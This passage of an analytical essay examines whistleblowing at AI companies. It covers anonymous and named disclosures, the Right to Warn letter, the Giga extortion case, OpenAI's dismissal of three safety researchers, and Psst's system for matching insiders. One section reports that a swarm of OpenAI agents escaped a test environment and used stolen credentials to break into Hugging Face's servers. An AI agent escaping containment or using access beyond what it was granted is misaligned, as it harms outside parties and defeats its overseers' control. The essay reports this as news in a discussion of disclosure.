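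Evidence from other industries is broader but has problems of its own. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers. The lower figure in each range counts only known cases, and the upper one assumes the worst wherever information was missing. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17% to 30%. All of these people are well known, so the percentages may not hold for the many whistleblowers who are not.

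Beri and Baker also argue that going public may deter retaliation, because everyone can see when a company punishes a known whistleblower. Results vary among the six named cases that AIWI has published. Three people founded organisations, and one, Shane Jones, still works at Microsoft, the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reports that he remains unemployed. An insider deciding whether to speak cannot know which outcome to expect.

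Kokotajlo's case supports the claim that speaking openly is expensive, but it also complicates the argument for anonymity. People paid attention because a named person had put most of his family's wealth at risk, and an anonymous poster would have struggled to prove they had done the same.

### The unnamed signatories of "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little duty to share what they know, and cannot all be trusted to share it voluntarily. They wrote that without effective government oversight of these companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

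Six of the 13 signed as "Anonymous", including all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was still leading a research team there when AIWI wrote up the case. The group said some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The Spokesman-Review mentioned in its coverage that senior leaders at OpenAI had raised fears of retaliation by Altman, which the Washington Post had reported the previous December.

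The six anonymous signatories had an advantage over a lone pseudonymous author. Seven people with reputations to protect signed alongside them, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. That gave readers some reason to believe the six were real employees, even though nobody outside the group could check.

The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who criticise them over risk, to support open criticism, and to create a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information publicly after other processes have failed. They accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process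 exists, people should try it first. They held that employees should remain free to go to the public until then.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous Integrity Line, which had opened about two months before the letter, according to AIWI. The disagreement is therefore over whether the existing process was adequate. The signatories had asked for one that also reached regulators and independent experts, which an internal hotline does not do.

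The letter contained few details, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained on the day the letter appeared. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer conceded that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

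Anonymity gives an author more freedom to publish details. A company can easily identify and sue a named signatory who reveals specifics, so the people readers have most reason to trust may be able to disclose the least.

### When other routes fail

If internal reporting worked well, few people would need to publish anything. Transformer identified a basic conflict of interest in OpenAI's system as of late 2025, because reports went through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. Most OpenAI staff could also be fired at any time and lose valuable future payouts. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, but AIWI still doubts that the policy's promises against retaliation are legally binding and finds it unclear how independent the people handling complaints are from executives.

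Official routes can also fail when a dangerous practice is legal, because a regulator may have no power to act on even a well-founded warning. "Right to Warn" notes that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

Even when an agency has the power to act on a complaint, the person who made it may never learn what happened. AIWI knows of no publicly disclosed action on the complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made to the SEC in July 2024, though five senators wrote to Altman after the complaint became public. The SEC investigates confidentially, so the lack of news doesn't mean it ignored the complaint. But an insider who believes a danger is urgent can't tell whether the agency is investigating confidentially or doing nothing. Among the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied, at least 40% had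 doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

AIWI goes further. It describes five of its 16 anonymous cases and asserts that in each, internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. This is hard to verify because news stories seldom reveal whether an unnamed source complained internally first, and some of the sources did not work for the company in question.

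In announcing the collection, AIWI also wrote that people in the six named cases had tried internal channels first, but its own index records an internal step in only four. The index lists the Right to Warn group and Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, as going directly outside. Beri and Baker found a similar mixture. Half of their whistleblowers reported internally first, and at least 83% eventually reported to an outside party. This is consistent with people going outside when internal reporting disappoints them, though a list of famous whistleblowers leaves out complaints that companies resolved quietly.

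### Evidence without a name

The third part of the argument is that readers can judge some evidence without knowing who supplied it. The documents leaked to Vox, for example, cast doubt on a chief executive's public account of what he knew, and readers could see why without having to trust the leaker.

AIWI's clearest example is Meta's chatbot policy, which Reuters revealed on 14 August 2025. According to AIWI, the source was an unnamed Meta employee. Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the 200-page document. It allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually", permitted racist hypotheticals, and let chatbots give false medical information with a disclaimer.

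After the leak, Meta confirmed and revised the document. AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries, and Meta overhauled its chatbot policies for teenagers. The leaker may have held a grudge, as at least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to, but a grudge would not have changed what Meta's lawyers had approved.

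OpenAI's safety testing is a harder case because the public had only people's accounts to rely on. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most advanced models from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, including one who had tested the o3 model. According to AIWI's summary, testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period, so a test lasting days could easily miss them. The sources also alleged that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. AIWI's summary includes no reply from OpenAI.

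AIWI reports that METR, an outside group that had evaluated OpenAI's models, corroborated the story, but it does not specify which claims METR supported. It also reports that congressional scrutiny and a debate about OpenAI's safety framework followed. Eight sources are much stronger evidence than one, particularly if they spoke to the reporters separately, but readers still had to trust the newspaper about who they were.

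OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. During those days, a letter to the board from "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees" appeared online, without supporting documents or a newspaper's backing. Gizmodo printed it in full. The writers accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". They alleged, among other things, that Altman had told researchers to delay reporting progress on secret projects and had ordered investigations of employees without management's knowledge. They also put staff turnover at about 50% between January 2018 and July 2020.

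The authors asked the board to extend its investigation back to August 2018, to invite private statements from former employees, and to protect anyone who came forward. They gave a contact address for other former staff and personally guaranteed everyone's anonymity. But a former employee could not tell whether the address belonged to old colleagues, a hoaxer or someone working for the company, and had little reason to rely on a personal guarantee from people who did not give their names.

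The letter first spread through a link on Hacker News. When the original page went down under heavy traffic, someone reposted the text on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had fallen out with Altman, shared that copy. The person who reposted the letter did not know whether it was authentic, but told Gizmodo that the authors had sent their thanks. Gizmodo found no evidence that the letter was real and warned that it might be a hoax, though it noted the "oddly specific details". OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Nobody appears to have established since who wrote the letter.

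The May 2024 revelations about OpenAI's exit terms make the letter slightly more believable, because those terms would explain why former staff had kept quiet. However, the letter does not mention them. Former employees who had signed the terms would have had good reason to leave them out, since mentioning the agreement was itself a breach. A hoaxer would probably have left them out too, not knowing about them.

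Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a comparable accusation under his own name. In an April 2025 court declaration, he called Altman a person of low integrity who "had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of company practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration was part of a filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI had countersued that week and accused Musk of "bad-faith tactics". Readers could consider all of this when judging Markov's motives, whereas they could not tell whether the people who wrote the 2023 letter had worked at OpenAI.

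### What AIWI's review can support

AIWI's collection is the largest body of evidence for the claim that anonymous disclosure works. AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026, six named and 16 anonymous. It separately reports tracking 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. It concludes that anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

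That comparison is poor evidence that insiders have become more likely to hide their names, because the totals partly reflect how AIWI built its database. AIWI chose which cases to include and plans to add more. It wrote a long study of each named case but only a short summary of each anonymous one. One of the six named entries, Right to Warn, covers seven people who gave their names.

The word "anonymous" also covers several kinds of source. Going by AIWI's descriptions, fewer than half of the 16 cases clearly rely on unnamed insiders.

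| Sources, as AIWI describes them | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former staff of the company | 7 | More than 30 xAI workers on users' requests for child sexual abuse material |
| People familiar with the matter or involved in it, employer not stated | 4 | The eight people on OpenAI's safety testing |
| Serving or former government officials, alone or with others | 3 | Six people, including senior Pentagon officials, on a dispute with Anthropic |
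| A mixture that includes named people | 2 | Nonprofit leaders on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics |

AIWI says all 16 cases became public through journalists, so its collection contains no clear example of an insider who published alone under a pseudonym and succeeded.

AIWI asked the named whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact any of the companies, so mistakes that a company could have corrected may remain. AIWI also made at least one counting error. Its summary attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven and six.

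Claims about outcomes need the most caution. AIWI notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a Washington Post story of February 2026 about the chatbot Grok. But it also says that a Business Insider story from September 2025 prompted criminal investigations in France. If so, the police were already interested in xAI before the Post published its story. Some other outcomes, such as damage to public trust in the industry, are judgements that the summary doesn't support with any measurement. The evidence is much stronger in the Meta case, because the company revised the same document that the employee had leaked.

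Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, later lost it. The source of the Panama Papers, a vast leak of records about offshore companies, was one of the two who kept it. Beri and Baker suspect that famous cases understate how often people seek anonymity. Four people are also far too few to estimate the odds of keeping it. But the Panama Papers show that a source can permanently withhold their name and still provide documents that change what the public knows.

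There is therefore fairly good evidence for keeping an insider's name from the public, but much weaker evidence for publishing without an editor. Meta's policy would have been just as genuine if the employee had posted all 200 pages on Substack, although Meta might have felt less pressure to confirm it. The eight people who described OpenAI's testing needed a newspaper more. If a pseudonymous author had posted their accounts without documents, readers would have had little more reason to believe them than to believe the November 2023 letter.

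## The companies' case against anonymous publication

The unsigned letter of November 2023 accused Sam Altman of deceit, and OpenAI had no obvious way to ask the people who wrote it how they knew. Companies object to accusations from people they cannot easily question, who may be competitors or extortionists, or may have taken data unlawfully. Customers may also leave before they hear the company's reply. AI laboratories also worry that leaks can expose trade secrets or dangerous technical detail.

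Companies mostly make these arguments when defending themselves. The fullest examples come from Delve; the startup Giga, which reported a $3 million extortion demand in December 2025; and OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Their arguments may still be sound, even though all three companies had a lot to lose.

### Questioning the accuser

When former employees give their names, the company knows what jobs they held, when they left and what they could have seen. If someone never worked on the project they describe, the company can point that out and reporters can ask that person about it. Anonymous authors choose which questions to answer. DeepDelver, for example, did not explain how the second source had obtained Delve's files.

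Knowing who made an accusation can help readers judge how much that person was in a position to see. Jared Steele, who publicly accused Giga of falsifying its revenue, said he had resigned after one day, according to Storyboard18's *IITian CEO alleges $3 million extortion attempt against AI startup Giga* (2025). Readers can conclude that he saw very little of the company's finances and that his claims about them depend on what others told or showed him. An anonymous author in his position could have truthfully written "I used to work at Giga" without saying how briefly.

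This objection is strong when the public has only someone's account, but much weaker when the evidence is the company's own records, because the company usually knows more about them than the person who leaked them. Meta could confirm its chatbot policy without learning who had passed it to Reuters. Delve did not need DeepDelver's name to answer the charge that every audit reached the same conclusions, since it could have asked a few customers for permission to publish final reports that differed.

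### Giga and the 70 GB

Varun Vummadi and Esha Manideep founded Giga in San Francisco in 2023 to build AI voice agents that talk to businesses' customers. In November 2025 the company raised $61 million in a round led by Redpoint Ventures, according to Business Today. It had hired Steele to lead demand generation, the work of attracting potential customers, New India Abroad reported.

In a thread on X that spread widely, Steele accused Giga of overstating its revenue, misleading staff about their titles and pay, and making them work 12-hour days. He posted under his own name. Other people's anonymous emails arrived around the same time, and Business Today gives this order of events:

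- **13 December:** An anonymous sender emailed Giga, threatening to send both founders to jail and to extract "10 times the value of the equities they stole". The sender demanded the return of "what is rightfully ours" and threatened to release material gradually from a "70 GB destruction stack".
- **15 December:** Steele wrote that a group of former employees and contractors had given him 70 GB of internal data. He said its recordings and documents showed false revenue figures, bribery of Fortune 500 companies, improper hiring in Dubai and employees cheated out of equity.
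- **23 December:** The anonymous group demanded $3 million, with instructions for buying Bitcoin and converting it to Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. It advised the founders to raise the money by selling some of their own shares.
- **25 December:** Giga denied all wrongdoing and said that a small group had illegally obtained confidential information and was trying to blackmail it. The company said it had told the police.

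Vummadi also posted a screenshot of an email demanding payment, which gave the public some evidence of a threat. The public had much less evidence about the conduct Steele alleged.

| | What they showed | What they only asserted |
|---|---|---|
| **Steele** | His name and his account of a workplace where he had spent one day | That the 70 GB proves fraud, bribery and the mistreatment of staff |
| **The anonymous senders** | Nothing to the public; Giga released what is known of their emails | That the founders had stolen their equity |
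| **Giga** | A screenshot of an email demanding money | That the allegations are false, and that the group took the data illegally and planned to distort it |

The news reports do not describe any particular document from the 70 GB, although Vummadi complained that people were misrepresenting data already circulating online. Storyboard18 reported that, by 29 December, Giga was planning legal action. A police investigation might establish who sent the emails, but it would not necessarily settle whether Giga had overstated its revenue. To settle that, someone would have to compare what the company told investors with its contracts and bank records.

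Both the email of 13 December and Steele's post two days later mention 70 GB. Steele's sources and the senders may have had the same files, or been the same people. But the matching figure does not show that Steele wrote the emails or knew about them, and the statement Business Today quotes does not name him. Vummadi, however, wrote on X that the group attempting the extortion was also making the allegations about Giga on social media. His wording casts suspicion of extortion on every former employee who had criticised the company there, including any who had never asked for money.

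Giga also cited the senders' use of Proton Mail as evidence of extortion. Using encrypted email is poor evidence, since DeepDelver also gave reporters an encrypted address and many newsrooms recommend them. The demand for money is much better evidence. Someone who offers to keep quiet for $3 million cannot easily claim to be acting for the public, because investors and customers would never have seen the files if Giga had paid.

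An X user quoted by New India Abroad unfairly asked why Giga needed the police if the data was fake. Extortion is a crime whether the material is real or forged, and a company with nothing to hide may still have customers' contracts to protect. But Giga said the senders had threatened to take "snippets" of its data and manipulate them, which implies that at least some of the files were genuine. Those files would still be genuine if this was blackmail, though the senders would then have a reason to exaggerate what they had.

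### Motives, with and without a name

A competitor benefits when an accusation drives away a company's customers, whether or not the accusation is true. Delve hinted that a competitor might be behind the accusations when it first replied to DeepDelver, and readers can't rule that out without knowing who the author is.

Someone with a bad motive can supply a genuine document and still mislead people by leaving out others. An email in which a salesperson proposes inflating a revenue figure looks damning if the reader can't see that the manager refused an hour later. Companies therefore have good reason to complain about selective leaks, and leakers have reason to publish whole documents and email threads. The company can also publish what is missing if that wouldn't expose customers or trade secrets. If it could easily supply the context and doesn't, readers have less reason to accept that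 the leak was misleading.

Giving a name does not end arguments about a whistleblower's motives either. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". The posts had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

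One suspicion was that Coxon might profit, since dire warnings about a company's technology also advertise its power. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he told Axios he did not stand to gain if his statements raised Anthropic's eventual market value, because he had left before his shares vested. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before vesting. This is a good answer to the suspicion, and he could hardly have given it anonymously, because it depends on when he joined and left.

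Later that month the online publication Pirate Wires questioned Coxon's independence in a post on X. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a copy of that post on a forum. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but Pirate Wires reported that, according to "familiar sources", the public relations firm DEY. was booking his interviews. The firm represents many prominent people who warn about AI. One source alleged that DEY. had arranged interviews in advance for one of them, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

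These two allegations differ in seriousness. Someone who suddenly becomes famous may well accept help with interview requests, which would not mean that anyone else had planned the resignation. Advance bookings for Soares would suggest that the firm knew what was coming, but Pirate Wires attributed that detail to a single source. It named none of its sources, so readers had to rely on anonymous claims to judge whether a named critic was being open with them.

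If Coxon did work with the firm, his denial was misleading and readers should trust him less when he describes his own conduct, but his criticism of the laboratories can be judged separately. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. paddo reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Both men knew the company from the inside, so neither was relying on Coxon's honesty.

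Motive matters more in Coxon's case than in that of Meta's chatbot policy, because he was offering his judgement and readers wanted to know what had shaped it. His name also allowed reporters to investigate his links to a public relations firm. Companies are right that anonymous authors escape this kind of scrutiny, but a name would not settle the question of motive.

### Stolen files and dangerous details

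Delve and Giga both claimed that their accusers had obtained data illegally. If a customer or employee breaks into a system to find evidence, others may copy the method with less justification, and the company must spend time and money finding out what the intruder took. A file obtained illegally may still be accurate.

Companies have a stronger case when the files contain other people's secrets, as the Delve drafts did. Delve's customers had not agreed to the risk of exposure, and some may have believed they were buying a proper audit. A newspaper could have described the drafts' repeated sentences and printed a few redacted pages instead.

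Leaks from a frontier laboratory could do wider damage. A document explaining how the company trains a model may save a competitor months of work. A test report may contain the exact prompts that made a model help with a weapon, or describe an unfixed security flaw. Insiders may also misjudge what is safe to release, because understanding the training method does not necessarily mean knowing what an attacker needs, and the company cannot retract the details once they are online.

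"Right to Warn" accepts part of this argument, agreeing that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. But the argument applies to technical details, and many serious allegations contain none. The claim that OpenAI gave testers only days to examine a model, for example, does not help anyone build or attack one.

Companies also decide for themselves what counts as secret, and they may be tempted to include whatever embarrasses them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the Fortune commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*,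 argues that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The three also write that OpenAI kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

The examples given by Turner, Scorah and Koch weaken the argument that insiders should leave disclosure to the company, although all three are advocates for whistleblowers and a company may need time to investigate before it announces anything.

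### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day. It said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The company told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what information had left the company or who had received it.

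*OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some of the information concerned how OpenAI builds its systems. If so, OpenAI had a legitimate commercial interest in protecting it. But the public could not check the source's claim, because the source was unnamed and OpenAI published no evidence.

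Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni replied under their own names in an open letter on 8 October. They denied dealing with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", and each described different circumstances:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.
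- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an OpenAI IT error, and had reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

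OpenAI responded on 9 October that the three had breached trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang's account may explain why OpenAI mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it in its first statement. It also suggests that the phrase "mishandled sensitive information" covered different kinds of conduct. Balesni's and OpenAI's accounts could both be true if he removed what he considered sensitive and the company used a different standard. OpenAI could not show the disputed material without disclosing it, and employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private. But it could have said what kind of rule each person broke. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI uncovered serious leaks or punished people for being too candid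 with an evaluator.

The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. According to *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post that sets out Aschenbrenner's account, the main official reason for his dismissal was a brainstorming memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says the company also told him that a separate memo about security was why he was fired rather than warned. *OpenAI #8* reports no known denial of this, but the claim remains one side's description of a private conversation.

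### Why an evaluator is different from the public

OpenAI complained about how Korbak, Wang and Balesni had treated information inside the company and, reportedly, about what they had given to an outside evaluator. They were not accused of publishing anything anonymously or going to the press.

An evaluator can receive information under a confidentiality agreement, question the person who supplied it, compare the answers with other evidence, and publish its conclusions without the dangerous details. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. A newsletter post, by contrast, reaches competitors and attackers at the same time as everyone else.

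Companies treat both as breaches because their rules depend on whether the employee had permission. OpenAI accused the three of acting "outside established company procedures", which would be just as true if the recipient were entirely trustworthy. The company can argue that it, rather than an individual employee, should decide who sees how its systems work. An evaluator may have weaker computer security than the laboratory, or may also work with a competitor. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does little to clarify the matter because it covers the media and outside authorities, and METR, a private nonprofit, is neither.

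OpenAI also told CBS News that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust. Unauthorised disclosure could do serious harm by weakening that trust. If managers expect safety researchers to pass on whatever they learn, they may stop inviting them to meetings and cut off their access to documents. The people best placed to notice a danger, including those who had never leaked anything, would then know less about it.

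But OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident at OpenAI. If staff may tell the evaluator only what the company has approved, the evaluator depends on the company it is examining. Koch and co-authors write that Korbak had served as a point of contact for one of the evaluators working on the incident, so he must have had permission to tell them something. The dispute is therefore about what he said or how he said it, and OpenAI has not described either.

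The dismissals may also discourage people from using the safer routes. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI answered "Right to Warn" in June 2024 by pointing to its Safety and Security Committee, among other things. The dismissed researchers addressed their October 2026 letter to that committee and other bodies, but also posted it publicly on X. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

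The three former employees are in a dispute with OpenAI, so they are not impartial witnesses to its culture. If their account is right, though, OpenAI has weakened its own case against anonymous publication. Telling an evaluator avoids most of the harms that companies complain about, but insiders who expect to lose their jobs for it have less reason to prefer it to posting anonymously.

### Damage before the reply

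A newspaper normally asks a company for comment before it publishes an accusation, so the denial appears in the same article. Anonymous authors can do this too, as DeepDelver did with Sim.ai, but no editor requires it. Delve lost a prominent customer and its place at Y Combinator within about three weeks of the first post, before any court or regulator had examined the evidence. An innocent company could suffer the same losses, and a later correction might not bring its customers back.

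Supporters of anonymous publication can reply that early warnings help customers, who would otherwise rely on worthless reports through a years-long investigation. That is a good reason to publish strong evidence quickly, but it does not justify publishing weak evidence too, such as the name in a test document that DeepDelver used against one Delve employee.

Delve could publish a rebuttal and pay for lawyers. An innocent employee might be able to do neither, and future employers could still find the accusation years later. Proof that the company had committed fraud would not clear that person, and might make the accusation seem more believable. DeepDelver could have left the name out without weakening the main allegation, since the 259 reports contain identical test results no matter who typed them.

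## The case for a trusted intermediary

DeepDelver used a test document to link a named Delve employee to the alleged fraud. An editor would probably have cut the name or asked for better evidence. Supporters of a trusted intermediary want someone to make that kind of decision before publication. They argue that insiders can stay anonymous to the public and their employer while a lawyer, nonprofit or journalist learns who they are and checks their evidence. Many of these supporters run such services, so they are recommending their own work.

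Still, an intermediary could have prevented other problems with the Delve posts. A lawyer could have advised DeepDelver before they explored Delve's systems, and a newsroom could have redacted the draft reports and printed Delve's answers next to the accusations.

### What lawyers and journalists each offer

A lawyer works for the client. Psst, the nonprofit that gives insiders legal help and stores their accounts, tells clients that they can walk away at any point. Legal advice is most useful early, because some mistakes are hard to undo. *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a page on the open-source tip service Hush Line, warns people not to take confidential information from work before talking to a lawyer. It adds that people who go to journalists first can sometimes lose their legal protection in the United States.

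A journalist, unlike the insider's lawyer, has no duty to act for the insider. "Our obligation is to serve readers, not sources", according to the *Washington Post note on use of confidential sources* (2004), a memo to the paper's staff. Under its rules, reporters do not promise to refrain from further reporting, and a source cannot change the terms of a quotation afterwards. An insider who regrets confiding in a reporter therefore may not be able to stop the story. However, a reporter can investigate the company independently and ask it to respond, which the lawyer has no duty to do.

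Both routes take time, and both involve another person whom the employer can press for the whistleblower's name. The employer might subpoena a reporter, and whether the reporter can refuse depends on the law where the case is heard. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources* advises broadcasters to consider whether unused footage would identify someone if a lawyer demanded the raw tapes. According to Nieman Lab (2019), a journalist should break a promise of anonymity only in the most exceptional circumstances, such as when identifying the source is the only way to prevent an imminent death. Anonymous authors who confide in nobody avoid this risk, though they may still leave identifying traces.

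### The first-mover problem

Insiders who share a concern may face a first-mover problem, in which each stays silent while waiting for someone else to speak. Mark MacGann, who disclosed more than 100,000 records about Uber, told GIJN that he waited many months for other worried colleagues to come forward first.

An invented example, for illustration only, shows how people who are willing to speak can end up saying nothing. Five employees of an AI company know that it skipped a safety test:

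- Ana will speak if at least one colleague does.
- Ben and Chloe will each speak if at least two colleagues do.
- Dan will speak if at least three colleagues do.
- Eve will not speak at all.

Nobody is willing to go first, so the public hears nothing. Yet if Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan came forward together, each would have three colleagues alongside them, which is enough for all four. They need an intermediary they can each tell in private, who can then let them know that the others exist. Finding one pair may not be enough, because if the intermediary introduced only Ana and Ben, Ana would be ready but Ben would still want a third person.

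Insiders who don't know about one another may also fail to combine their evidence. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer and co-founder of Psst, gave an example in Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025). Three people at Meta each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each went to a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never came out. Gibson did not identify them, so outsiders can't check whether their information fitted together.

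### How Psst matches insiders

Psst opened its online "safe" in January 2025 to address both difficulties. Gibson told GIJN that she and her colleagues loosely modelled it on Callisto, a system that matches college students who report the same person for sexual assault. Callisto can match reports by a unique identifier for the accused. Matching is harder for Psst because two employees may describe the same problem in different words or file it under different headings.

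A deposit works as follows:

1. The insider visits the site from a personal device with no work software on it, chooses what Psst may do with the information, and writes an account. The insider's browser encrypts the account before sending it.
2. The insider can add tags for the company, the department and the type of concern, and a way to be reached.
3. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two deposits appear to match, a lawyer decrypts both to confirm it, then contacts each depositor separately.
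4. The lawyers check the story and help gather documents. The depositors decide whether to join forces, and whether to go to a regulator, Congress or a journalist, or drop the matter.

Neither depositor learns who the other is unless they later choose to work together. When a group wants publicity, Psst approaches reporters it trusts who specialise in the subject, or a reporter already investigating the company, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

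What the lawyers read depends on the option that the depositor chose. Psst offers three:

| Option | What Psst's lawyers read, and when |
|---|---|
| Legal advice now | The full account, straight away; they aim to arrange a meeting within five days |
| Contact only after a match | The tags at first, and the full account once another deposit appears to match |
| Private storage | Nothing, according to Psst; the depositor keeps a dated record for possible later use |

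The second and third options rely on the lawyers keeping their word. Psst says only its legal team has the key that decrypts deposits. This protects the contents from thieves and other staff, but a lawyer could still read a deposit early. Gibson acknowledged this weakness to TIME and described plans for a version in which even she could not read deposits without a match. TIME also pointed out that an opponent could sue Psst to obtain the key. Psst promises to fight any such suit, and it regards its conversations with depositors as protected by legal privilege, which lets clients keep discussions with their lawyers confidential.

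The tags are a smaller weakness. Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can look for matches, but it also claims that anyone who broke into the database would see only garbled code. If a startup has two people in its security department, those tags could narrow the source to the two of them. Insiders can leave the tags out, but then Psst has nothing to match.

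Depositors can stay anonymous to Psst by leaving an encrypted email address that does not contain their name. A lawyer can then advise them without learning who they are, but cannot look up whether they work at the company.

### Proving employment without giving a name

The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard has built prototypes to solve this problem. Nora Trapp, one of its engineers, describes a method that uses a fake grocery list. The software generates a random list, and the employee emails it from a work account to a personal one, so the employer sees only a grocery list. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature, as many servers do to combat spam. The employee uploads the email, and the software checks the signature and the list, then issues a credential confirming that its holder has an address at that company.

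The credential proves that someone works at the company but not that they are honest or saw what they describe. A company could ask a loyal employee to make a false deposit to find out whether anyone else had complained. The employee would have a valid credential, and a call from Psst about a match would reveal that someone else had complained, unless the lawyers recognised the false deposit before they called. Trapp expects lawyers and journalists to filter out false reports at that stage.

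The lab also designed a way to match reports without relying on a lawyer's restraint. The insider's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it, then splits the result into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. No server can read its fragment. Once enough reports about the same company and type of issue have arrived, the servers release their fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports. The recipient needs most of the fragments but not all, so one broken or dishonest server cannot block the process.

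The recipient, not the insider, decides how many reports are required. If Psst required two, Ana's and Ben's reports would be opened together, even though Ben wanted two colleagues to report with him. He would not have to go public, but a lawyer would have read his account earlier than he intended.

In mid-2026 Psst was still advertising a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version of the safe, and depositors have to trust the lawyers until that version is ready.

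### What Psst has achieved so far

Gibson told GIJN that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees. Its matching system had found at least one person whose concerns and information resembled those of an anonymous colleague. Most depositors wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. These figures come from Psst itself and are better evidence of demand for free legal advice than of successful matching.

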